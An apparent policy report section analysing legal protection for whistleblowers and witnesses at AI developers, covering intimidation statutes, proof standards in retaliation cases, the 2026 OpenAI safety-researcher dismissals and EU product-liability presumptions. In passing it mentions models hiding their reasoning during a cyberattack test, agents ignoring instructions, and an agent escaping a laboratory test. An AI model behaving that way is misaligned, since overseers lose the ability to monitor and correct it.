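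The maximum prison terms are 5 years under section 1505, 20 years under section 1512(b) and 10 years under section 1513(e). Violating Rule 21F-17 usually leads to a civil fine, and the rule is the easiest of the four to enforce. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a warning that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC imposed the fine even though it knew of no one the warning had silenced.

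Intent is much harder to prove in the criminal cases. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court overturned an accounting firm's conviction for having staff destroy documents about its client Enron, because the jury wasn't told it had to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court also noted that persuading someone to withhold evidence can be innocent, as when a lawyer advises a client not to hand over a privileged document.

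Suppose the FTC has called a safety engineer on an H-1B visa to testify. If her manager tells her the day before, "Remember that you signed a confidentiality agreement," he has probably committed no crime, although the reminder could mislead her into thinking she may not answer. If he says, "Think about your visa before you answer questions about the July tests," he has made a threat aimed at testimony in a pending proceeding, and sections 1505 and 1512(b) could apply. If he says nothing and she never gets another promotion, prosecutors would have almost no basis for a case, though she might have a retaliation claim.

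Under the same tests, the criminal statutes fit OpenAI's earlier conduct poorly. The SEC complaint cited section 1513(e), but there is no public evidence that OpenAI had punished anyone for reporting a crime to federal officers. The 2025 subpoenas sought messages about a state bill, which was not a federal proceeding. The statutes may fit better now that the FTC is investigating, because a federal appeals court held in 1970 that an FTC investigation can count as a proceeding under section 1505.

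These federal statutes don't cover state investigations, so state law protects California's investigation of OpenAI. California Penal Code section 136.1 makes it a crime to maliciously dissuade a witness from testifying in an inquiry authorised by law. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman in October asking him to protect whistleblowers. Their informal letter doesn't trigger section 1505, which covers inquiries by a chamber or committee of Congress but not by individual members. The letter could still help to show later that the company knew lawmakers were watching.

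### Documented pressure and feared pressure

The best-documented pressure consists of written terms and demands. OpenAI acknowledged the equity clause, and Kwon published the subpoena requests. There is no documented case of OpenAI cancelling vested equity, and no proof that it sent the subpoenas to frighten anyone.

There is less evidence about fear, but it points in the same direction. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, began a public criticism of the subpoenas by calling it "possibly a risk to my whole career". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* notes that he also referred to the earlier crisis over confidentiality agreements. No punishment was reported, but a senior employee thought that mild criticism of a legal tactic might endanger his career, and junior staff probably have more to worry about.

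Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Another believed that contacting the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. That belief is often wrong, because the law protects many reports to the authorities whatever the contract says. An agency could easily reduce fear based on this mistake by publishing a one-page list of what employees may tell it. The quotations come without the survey's full results, so it is unclear how common these views are.

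After the October 2026 dismissals, Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, told reporters that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. The three researchers made a similar claim in their letter to OpenAI, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes. They had an interest in the dispute and were reporting what others had told them, so the claim needs checking with current staff.

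*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) uses research from other industries to explain why employees hold back from outside reviewers. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking will change anything, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaching a contract. The paper also cites a study in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. That could matter at a developer about to go public, where one employee's frank answer to a reviewer might cost every colleague money.

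Nobody knows how much AI employees censor themselves, because people who withhold concerns rarely say so. An outside evaluator could run the same anonymous survey at several developers every six months, asking staff whether they had withheld a safety concern and from whom. If reports of withheld concerns rose sharply at one company after a dismissal but did not change at the others, that would be much better evidence of a chilling effect than anything published so far.

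### Countermeasures and their costs

Taking a sworn statement early preserves a witness's account before memory fades or pressure builds. Wilson and colleagues describe the delays in the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The government took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint, and three more passed before lawyers took his deposition. He died by suicide before it was finished. A court will usually exclude a sworn statement if the witness doesn't testify and the other side never had a chance to question them. One exception is when the party objecting to the statement wrongfully caused the witness's absence. An early statement also records any mistakes the witness makes, and the company's lawyers will use every later correction against them. The witness should therefore swear only to what they saw or heard, and leave out guesses about motive.

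Reporting anonymously can weaken a witness's position if she later claims retaliation. To prove retaliation, an employee generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected that she had reported something. A company that never learned her name can say it dismissed her for other reasons. Her lawyer should keep a dated copy of the report and any evidence that managers had guessed who wrote it.

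Investigators should also interview witnesses without the company's lawyers in the room. When the FTC takes testimony from a named person under a civil investigative demand, the witness's own lawyer is the only one who may attend for that side. But the company often chooses and pays for that lawyer, who may represent several colleagues at once. Investigators should ask who is paying and whether the witness would like a separate lawyer. Legal ethics rules also limit government lawyers' contact with a company's current managers without its lawyers' consent, although former employees are generally free to talk. Rule 21F-17 lets SEC staff speak directly to an employee who has contacted them. The main drawbacks are the expense of an independent lawyer for each witness and the risk that someone will reveal privileged advice.

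A written safe-conduct is a company's promise not to punish employees for talking to a named auditor. It should say which subjects and channels it covers and whether staff may meet the auditor alone. This would prevent disputes like the one over Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 for an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Homewood and colleagues recommend that managers tell staff exactly what their confidentiality agreements cover and what they should share with reviewers.

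Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR, but model architectures are excluded from these conversations too. The exclusion is reasonable for security, but an employee who feared that a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning couldn't explain the details to METR. Anthropic could let one or two METR staff receive such concerns under stricter security. A company can also withdraw permission for staff to speak, so that permission should be part of the employment contract, where an employee could enforce it.

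A protective order can limit disclosure of a witness's name to the other side's outside lawyers and forbid them to share it. In federal criminal cases, prosecutors can also ask for an order under 18 U.S.C. 1514 that prohibits harassing a witness. Most investigations of AI developers are civil and haven't reached a court, so these orders often aren't available when the pressure starts. The accused company also can't fully test a witness's credibility without knowing who the witness is, so judges are likely to lift the secrecy before trial.

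Interim reinstatement gives a dismissed whistleblower their job back while the case continues. Under California law, a judge can order it if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees. This is probably the most powerful protection for witnesses still at the company, because they can see that a dismissal may not last. It is also the hardest for an AI developer to accept, because the company would have to give someone it says it can't trust renewed access to its most valuable secrets.

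Paid leave is a sensible compromise where the company has some evidence of a leak. At the median pay that Ganz and Koch give for Anthropic engineers, six months of leave would cost about $280,000, which a large developer can easily afford. The employee would keep her income and, if the employer agreed, her visa sponsorship, and she could continue earning equity on the same condition. She would no longer see what was happening inside the company, so investigators should ask her which records matter before her access ends.

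## Proving that an employee was punished for speaking

An employer that dismisses a whistleblower almost always gives another reason, and that reason may be partly true. For example, an engineer who warned her managers about a model may also have sent a confidential file to her personal email. A court has to decide what part her warning played in the dismissal, usually without any document that states the real motive. The outcome can depend on how much she has to prove and how much the company has to prove.

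### The McDonnell Douglas test

Many US courts use a test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, had taken part in a protest that blocked the roads to an aircraft factory that had laid him off. When he applied for a new job there, the company rejected him and cited the protest. The Supreme Court set out three stages for deciding such cases without direct evidence of motive, and courts later adapted them to retaliation:

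1. The employee offers evidence that she made a protected report, that the company later dismissed her, and that the two were linked. A short gap between them is often enough.
2. The company offers a lawful reason for the dismissal. It has only a burden of production here, so it doesn't have to convince anyone that the reason is true.
3. The employee has to convince the judge or jury that this reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

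The employee has the burden of persuasion throughout the case. She might cast doubt on the company's stated reason by showing that its explanation changed, or that a colleague who broke the same rule kept his job. But many courts accept a mistaken reason if the company honestly believed it. A developer could therefore win if it sincerely but wrongly concluded that an engineer had leaked a design.

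Employees often have to prove a strong link between their report and their dismissal. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), a case under federal discrimination law, the Supreme Court required proof of but-for causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted without the complaint. Some states require more. In Tennessee, where xAI has large data centres, the whistleblower statute covers only employees dismissed solely for refusing to take part in illegal activity or keep quiet about it.

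### The contributing-factor test

Congress chose an easier test for federal employees in 1989, and later extended it to airline staff and to employees of listed companies. California adopted it in 2003 for claims under section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It has two steps:

1. The employee proves, by a preponderance of the evidence, that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal.
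2. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Some courts kept applying McDonnell Douglas in California anyway, until the state's Supreme Court rejected the practice in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in home improvement stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson couldn't show that the sales figures were a pretext. The California court held that he didn't need to show pretext. An employee whose sales really were poor can still win if his report contributed to his dismissal and the company can't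 prove that it would have dismissed him for the sales alone.

The US Supreme Court considered whether whistleblowers must prove motive in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a case under the law for listed companies. Trevor Murray, a research analyst at the bank UBS, reported that its traders were pressing him to slant his research in their favour. UBS dismissed him and blamed cost cuts. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that Murray had to show that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that UBS bore him ill will. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again because the jury instructions would have let him win if his report merely tended to affect the decision, even if it hadn't actually played a part.

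Both measures aimed at AI developers follow this model. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, uses the same two steps for the safety staff it covers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would adopt the aviation law's burdens of proof. Article 21(5) of the EU Whistleblower Directive goes further by not requiring the employee to offer any evidence of a link between the report and the punishment.

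| Rule | What the employee must prove | What the employer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas, under US discrimination law | The employer's reason is a pretext, and it would not have dismissed her without the complaint | Nothing; it only has to offer a lawful reason |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 and SB 53 | Her protected report contributed to the dismissal | It would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
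| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Her protected report contributed to the dismissal | It would have dismissed her anyway, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Article 21(5) of the EU Directive | She made a report that the Directive covers and then suffered harm | It had properly justified grounds; national law sets the standard of proof |

Since 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has also made the link easier to prove by presuming retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The employer can rebut this presumption, and like both tests, it applies only if the law protected what the employee said.

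### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer tells California's attorney general that the company made a false safety claim. In the same month, she breaks a rule on confidential files. The company dismisses her. The jury thinks it 60% likely that her report contributed to the dismissal and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

These figures are compatible, because managers can hold a report against someone whom they would have dismissed for the files alone. In 100 cases with this evidence, we would expect:

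- 40 in which the company would have kept her if she hadn't reported
- 20 in which the report contributed, but the company would have dismissed her anyway
- 40 in which the report played no part

A but-for test requires the engineer to show that the company would have kept her if she had not made the report. The chance of that is only 40%, so she loses if the threshold is 50%.

She wins under the contributing-factor test. There is a 60% chance that her report contributed to her dismissal, which is enough for the first step. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If we treat that standard as 75%, the 60% chance that it would have done so falls short. The company would win if the second step required only a preponderance of the evidence.

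Changing the evidence shows where the two tests disagree:

| Chance that the report contributed | Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | But-for test at 50% | Contributing-factor test, employer held to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Company wins | Employee wins |
| 60% | 80% | Company wins | Company wins |
| 45% | 60% | Company wins | Company wins |
| 80% | 30% | Employee wins | Employee wins |

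Once the employee has passed the first step, the tests give different results only when the company's chance is between 50% and 75%. No court assigns percentages like this, and the 75% is only illustrative. When a federal judge in Brooklyn polled his colleagues in 1978, their figures for the standard ran from about 60% to 75%. If the threshold were 60%, the company in the first row would be right at it.

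Under Article 21(5), the result depends on what the company must prove. If it has to show that the report played no part, it loses, because the probability of that is 40%. If it only has to show that it would have dismissed her anyway, it wins in a country that applies a more-likely-than-not standard. The Directive's preamble supports the first reading, under which the employer should show that its action had no link with the report.

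### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning.

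That ability was in dispute inside OpenAI by the summer. Hindustan Times reports that staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking developers not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

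METR, the outside evaluator, had also contracted Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, to help read the logs of the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and he exchanged messages with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on the encrypted app Signal. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the article "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak and questioned several employees, including the three. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Security staff examined the phones and saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt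 to disappear. A week later, on 1 October according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

The researchers stayed silent for a week, then published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. The next day, the company said publicly that it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

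### The reasons and the replies

OpenAI has not published its evidence against any of the three researchers. The reasons below are the ones they say the company gave them.

| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with a third party through unsanctioned channels, and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but its use wasn't the only reason |
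| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and used disappearing messages | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same as for Korbak |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

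Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni publicly invited the company to send the three fired researchers any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it wouldn't because he considered the dismissals pretextual. He believes OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

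OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of a pretext at this stage. Employers in California generally don't have to give a reason for a dismissal, and their lawyers usually advise them to say little. It is more striking that OpenAI hasn't said what it objects to in Wang's case. If the access itself wasn't a problem, the objection must be to something else, such as what she did with an email. She denies sharing the contents with anyone.

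Some public evidence also supports OpenAI. It began the inquiry because of a press leak, which any developer would want to trace, and it had tolerated blunt criticism for some time before the dismissals. The blog thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%, and another in which Korbak said he was very happy to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI does. OpenAI could have lost patience later, but these posts make it harder to argue that criticism alone was enough to get someone dismissed.

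In their letter, the researchers also worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with outside auditors. That hasn't happened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four embedded assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the terms unacceptable. One term prevents Apollo Research, another assessor, from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. We can learn little from this about why OpenAI dismissed three people six weeks earlier.

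### Whether the law covered their speech

A court would have to decide whether the law protects what the three said before reaching either test, and this is probably the weakest part of any claim they bring. Section 1102.5 protects reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes to be illegal. No law forbids a developer from building a model whose reasoning people can't read, and nothing public shows that Balesni called the new designs illegal. He might have a claim if he told a manager that the designs would breach OpenAI's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

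SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, and people on safety teams are the most likely to qualify for this protection. The executive Balesni discussed his proposal with may count as a manager with authority over him. But the danger has to be specific and meet the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Warning that a type of design would make models harder to control in future might not be specific enough, but an employee who reported that a particular unreleased model had hidden its reasoning during a cyberattack test would have a much better chance of qualifying.

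Korbak's complaint about METR's access has a similar problem, because no law entitled METR to more. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code restrict employers from threatening dismissal to control employees' politics, so she might argue that OpenAI punished her for political activity. But she would probably have to meet a harder test, because the contributing-factor rule applies only to claims under section 1102.5.

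The researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt have no clear protection because neither is a public authority or part of OpenAI's management. OpenAI might therefore be able to admit that it dismissed Korbak for talking to METR about safety and still defeat a whistleblower claim, though the admission would reflect badly on the company.

Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to dismiss someone because it believes he may report a violation to the authorities. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and Korbak was an obvious witness. If OpenAI dismissed him because of what he might tell the state, the law would cover him even though he had only talked to METR. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dismissed him for that reason.

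### How each test would apply

If a court found that the law protected some of what the three said, the short gap between Balesni's proposal in August and his dismissal on 1 October would help him at the first stage of McDonnell Douglas. OpenAI could then cite its policies on sensitive information, though it would have to say more precisely what each person did. Balesni would have to prove that this reason was a pretext. If OpenAI's managers honestly believed he had leaked the designs, he would probably lose, even if he hadn't.

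Under the contributing-factor test, Balesni would only have to show that his protected warning played some part in his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him even if he had not given the warning. Its honest belief in a leak would still matter, but it would have to show that it normally dismisses people on that much evidence.

The court would have to do this separately for each researcher. OpenAI gave them different reasons, and a strong case against one wouldn't prove anything about the other two. These records would probably matter most:

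- **The decision to dismiss.** Drafts, approvals and messages should show who decided, when, and whether they discussed the researchers' safety work. A dated decision that came before a researcher's warning would almost end that researcher's claim.
- **The other employees whom OpenAI questioned.** If some of them had also used Signal to talk to outsiders, but hadn't campaigned on safety and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence for the three. If none of them had, it would help OpenAI.
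- **The Signal messages.** Greenblatt may have copies or screenshots, and security staff may have photographed what they saw on the phones.
- **OpenAI's instructions to staff after the attack.** By late July it should have expected lawsuits and told employees to stop deleting messages about the incident. If Korbak ignored such an instruction, disappearing messages would be a serious breach. If nobody had sent one, they look more like the ordinary security habit he says they were.
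- **The permission to talk to outsiders.** Balesni says that OpenAI authorised his contact with Greenblatt, and Engadget quotes the letter's claim that the three acted "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If so, there should be emails or calendar entries to confirm it, and the executives could testify.
- **Email access logs and Wang's request to lose access.** These would show how often she opened the executive's messages, whether she forwarded anything, and whether she really did ask nearly a year earlier.

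OpenAI holds most of these records, and the researchers could demand them in discovery only after filing a claim. The letter asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which suggests that the earlier rules may have been unclear. If a court found that they were, OpenAI would have a harder time proving that it would have dismissed any employee who broke them.

No claim by the three had been reported by late November 2026, but an employee generally has three years to sue for damages under section 1102.5, and a claim might never appear in a public court file if their contracts require arbitration. California's lawsuit of 16 November is about the safety of OpenAI's testing, and the three are not parties to it. But Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles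 Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state tries to prove that, it may ask for records of how OpenAI treated staff who objected, which could include records of the dismissals.

A former xAI engineer has sued in California, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Section 1102.5 may cover his complaints about bias more easily than a warning about opaque reasoning, because discrimination is already illegal in many settings.

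In the Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the OpenAI dismissals expose the risks of self-regulation. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative and is not a neutral observer, but his point doesn't depend on OpenAI having retaliated. If the dismissals were justified, OpenAI currently cannot convince outsiders of that without publishing private information about its former staff. A confidential, independent review would serve the company better than another statement.

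### The January 2026 dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations, and had worried that it could harm users and that the company couldn't reliably keep children out. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She said the accusation was false.

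The main difference from the autumn cases is that OpenAI's stated reason was unrelated to her objection. A judge could examine the complaint against her, the interviews and the company's treatment of similar complaints without deciding anything about adult mode. If the complaint was sound, this makes it easier for OpenAI to prove that it acted for an independent reason. In Korbak's case, the alleged misconduct was part of his safety work, and a judge would struggle to separate the two.

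Coverage would also be a problem for her. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an objection to a lawful product, however sensible. It would protect her objection if she had told a manager that the product would break a law, such as one that protects children from sexual material. SB 53 wouldn't help, because the harm she feared is far from a catastrophic risk.

### Does the test shield misconduct?

Employers object that the contributing-factor test protects people who deserve to lose their jobs. In the worked example, the company loses even though it would probably have dismissed the engineer anyway. If there were 100 such cases, it would lose them all, including 40 in which her report had played no part. An employee who expects to be dismissed could also raise a safety concern first and claim protection. The test worries AI developers more than most employers, because one leaked design may be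 worth billions and they may have to act on suspicions they can't prove.

The usual reply is that an employer with good records can win. A company that writes down its reasons, applies its rules to everyone and keeps the evidence can often raise its chance of winning from 60% to 80%. The employee can't do much to improve her own chance, because she can't see the company's files. If the company decided to dismiss her before she spoke, the dated record of that decision should defeat her claim.

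The but-for test also produces errors, because in the same 100 cases the engineer would always lose, including the 40 in which the company dismissed her because of her report. A 75% threshold in effect treats leaving a punished whistleblower without a remedy as three times as bad as making a company pay when it would have dismissed her anyway. If the probability that it would have dismissed her anyway is exactly 75%, ruling for the employee is wrong three times as often as ruling for the company, so the two rulings do equal harm on average only if a wrongful win for the company is three times as serious. That ratio seems reasonable for a frontier developer, where one unpunished retaliation could silence hundreds of colleagues who know about a danger. It would be harder to justify for a dispute over expenses at a small shop.

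Experience under the listed-company law also suggests that employees don't win easily under this test. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the law's first three years and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first decision and 6.5% on appeal. Many lost because officials decided that the law didn't cover them or their complaint. Some of those claims were surely weak, and the figures are old, but the results are hard to reconcile with the fear that any employee who complains becomes impossible to dismiss.

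The objection is strongest when the employee has destroyed evidence that the company needs. If a researcher deleted messages to a suspected leaker after learning of the inquiry, it would be unfair to hold the company to the 75% standard as though it had all the records. But a judge can already tell the jury about the deletion or let it infer that the messages were damaging. That is better than lowering the standard for every employer, since most employers hold far more of the evidence than the people they dismiss.

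## Existing rules that move the burden of proof to the stronger party

Dismissal law makes an employer prove part of its case, largely because the employer has the files. In other fields, courts and legislators have also moved some or all of the burden of proof to the stronger party, because that party controls the evidence, has obstructed the other side, or wants to do something dangerous. These rules differ in what the weaker party has to show first and in how easily the stronger party can answer.

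### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, even if nobody was careless. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, and in five situations the court must presume part of her case.

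| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The claimant has established a defect, and her harm is typical of it | The defect caused the harm |
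| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The presumption for failing to disclose penalizes obstruction, while the other presumptions mostly make up for the manufacturer's better knowledge of its product. Under the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so a developer gains nothing by never recording what its system did. The preamble also provides that a claimant who says that proof is too difficult doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

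The preamble also says that disclosure can include documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying its evidence. US discovery generally reaches only documents that already exist. A European judge could therefore order a developer to produce a readable list of the times its agent ignored an instruction, while an American litigant might receive millions of lines of raw logs.

The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions. How hard this is depends on national law, because the Directive doesn't set a standard of proof. Suppose a German judge thinks it 60% likely that an AI system was defective. German judges normally need to be close to certain, so the claimant would lose. If the judge accepts that proof is excessively difficult, 60% should be enough to count as "likely", and the manufacturer then has to prove that the system was not defective. German law normally requires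 full proof to rebut a legal presumption, so the claimant would win on the same evidence.

According to the preamble, the aim was to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden nevertheless reads the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal. Sweden's reading seems right in the German example, although the claimant must still meet the "likely" threshold before the burden shifts.

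A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably rely on this defence, since they often can't predict what a model will do. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer that saw the behaviour in its own tests shouldn't be able to use the defence. Claimants therefore have a strong reason to ask for test records.

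The Directive has two gaps that matter for investigations of AI developers. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company like Hugging Face could not, and individuals cannot claim for property or data they use only for work. The Directive also covers only products on the EU market or in service there, which excludes an agent that escapes from a laboratory test in California.

The Directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", and the old rules from 1985 covered products marketed before that date, so a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this by changing the Directive's date to 8 December. AI products already on sale stay under the old rules until an update, or their own continued learning, modifies them substantially. No court has yet been able to apply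 the presumptions, so their effect is unknown.

### Progress in the member states

Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most looked likely to miss the deadline. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The paper did not count Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October. Austria's bill had not reached parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

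Germany's law is more useful to claimants than the Directive requires. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can also order outsiders, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. Outsiders can withhold trade secrets. They may face penalties for refusing an order, but their refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer. The court can also appoint an expert to examine highly sensitive material, such as source code or training data, in a separate procedure that only the other side's lawyers can follow. This looks better than the locked room that OpenAI offered the newspapers, because the expert answers to the court and the claimant doesn't have to do the searching.

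The Directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but some national drafts differ from it. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty would be enough to trigger the last presumption in the table. A manufacturer that loses a case because of this could argue that the national law breaches the Directive.

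When a state is late in putting a directive into national law, injured people are worse off, because the directive doesn't bind private companies until then. A person hurt by an AI product in such a state can ask judges to read existing law in line with the Directive, and may be able to sue the state, but she can't simply invoke the presumptions against the developer. The Commission can take a late state to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for delay over the Whistleblower Directive, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). That page is about another directive that states have been late to adopt, which also contains a presumption. It requires platforms such as Uber to treat workers as employees if the platforms direct and control their work. Only three states had adopted it by late November.

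Britain is outside the EU and keeps its 1987 law for now. In October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, and it expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes its two main tools as a rebuttable presumption that the fault caused the harm and court orders to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under the text on the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Liability Directive* page, a court must presume a breach of the relevant duty of care if the defendant disobeys an order to disclose or preserve evidence.

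The Product Liability Directive has no equivalent rule on preservation. It requires a defendant to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deleted a log last year can truthfully say it no longer has it. The claimant would then have to rely on the Directive's presumption for cases of excessive difficulty or on national rules about destroyed evidence, much as American litigants rely on adverse inferences when records are lost.

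The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it in a notice of 6 October 2025. Some member states and members of the European Parliament had tried to save it, according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025).

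The Parliament's consumer protection committee called the law premature and unnecessary, while a study for its legal affairs committee recommended extending it to all software. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises the draft for vague thresholds and for a clause that might have excluded AI systems that only advise a human. It also accepts that US Vice President JD Vance's criticism of EU regulation at a summit in Paris, just before the announcement, may have influenced the Commission. But the proposal was already in trouble, and there is no direct evidence that American pressure decided the outcome.

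The withdrawal mostly hurts people whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover. Someone who loses money because of an AI system, or a business whose servers an AI agent damages, has to prove fault under national law, and neither directive makes that easier.

### Disappearances and injuries in custody

A state can control evidence more completely than a company. In September 1981, armed men seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in a car park in Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras. He was never found, and the government denied holding him. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can't use a lack of evidence as a defense when the evidence can't be obtained without the state's cooperation.

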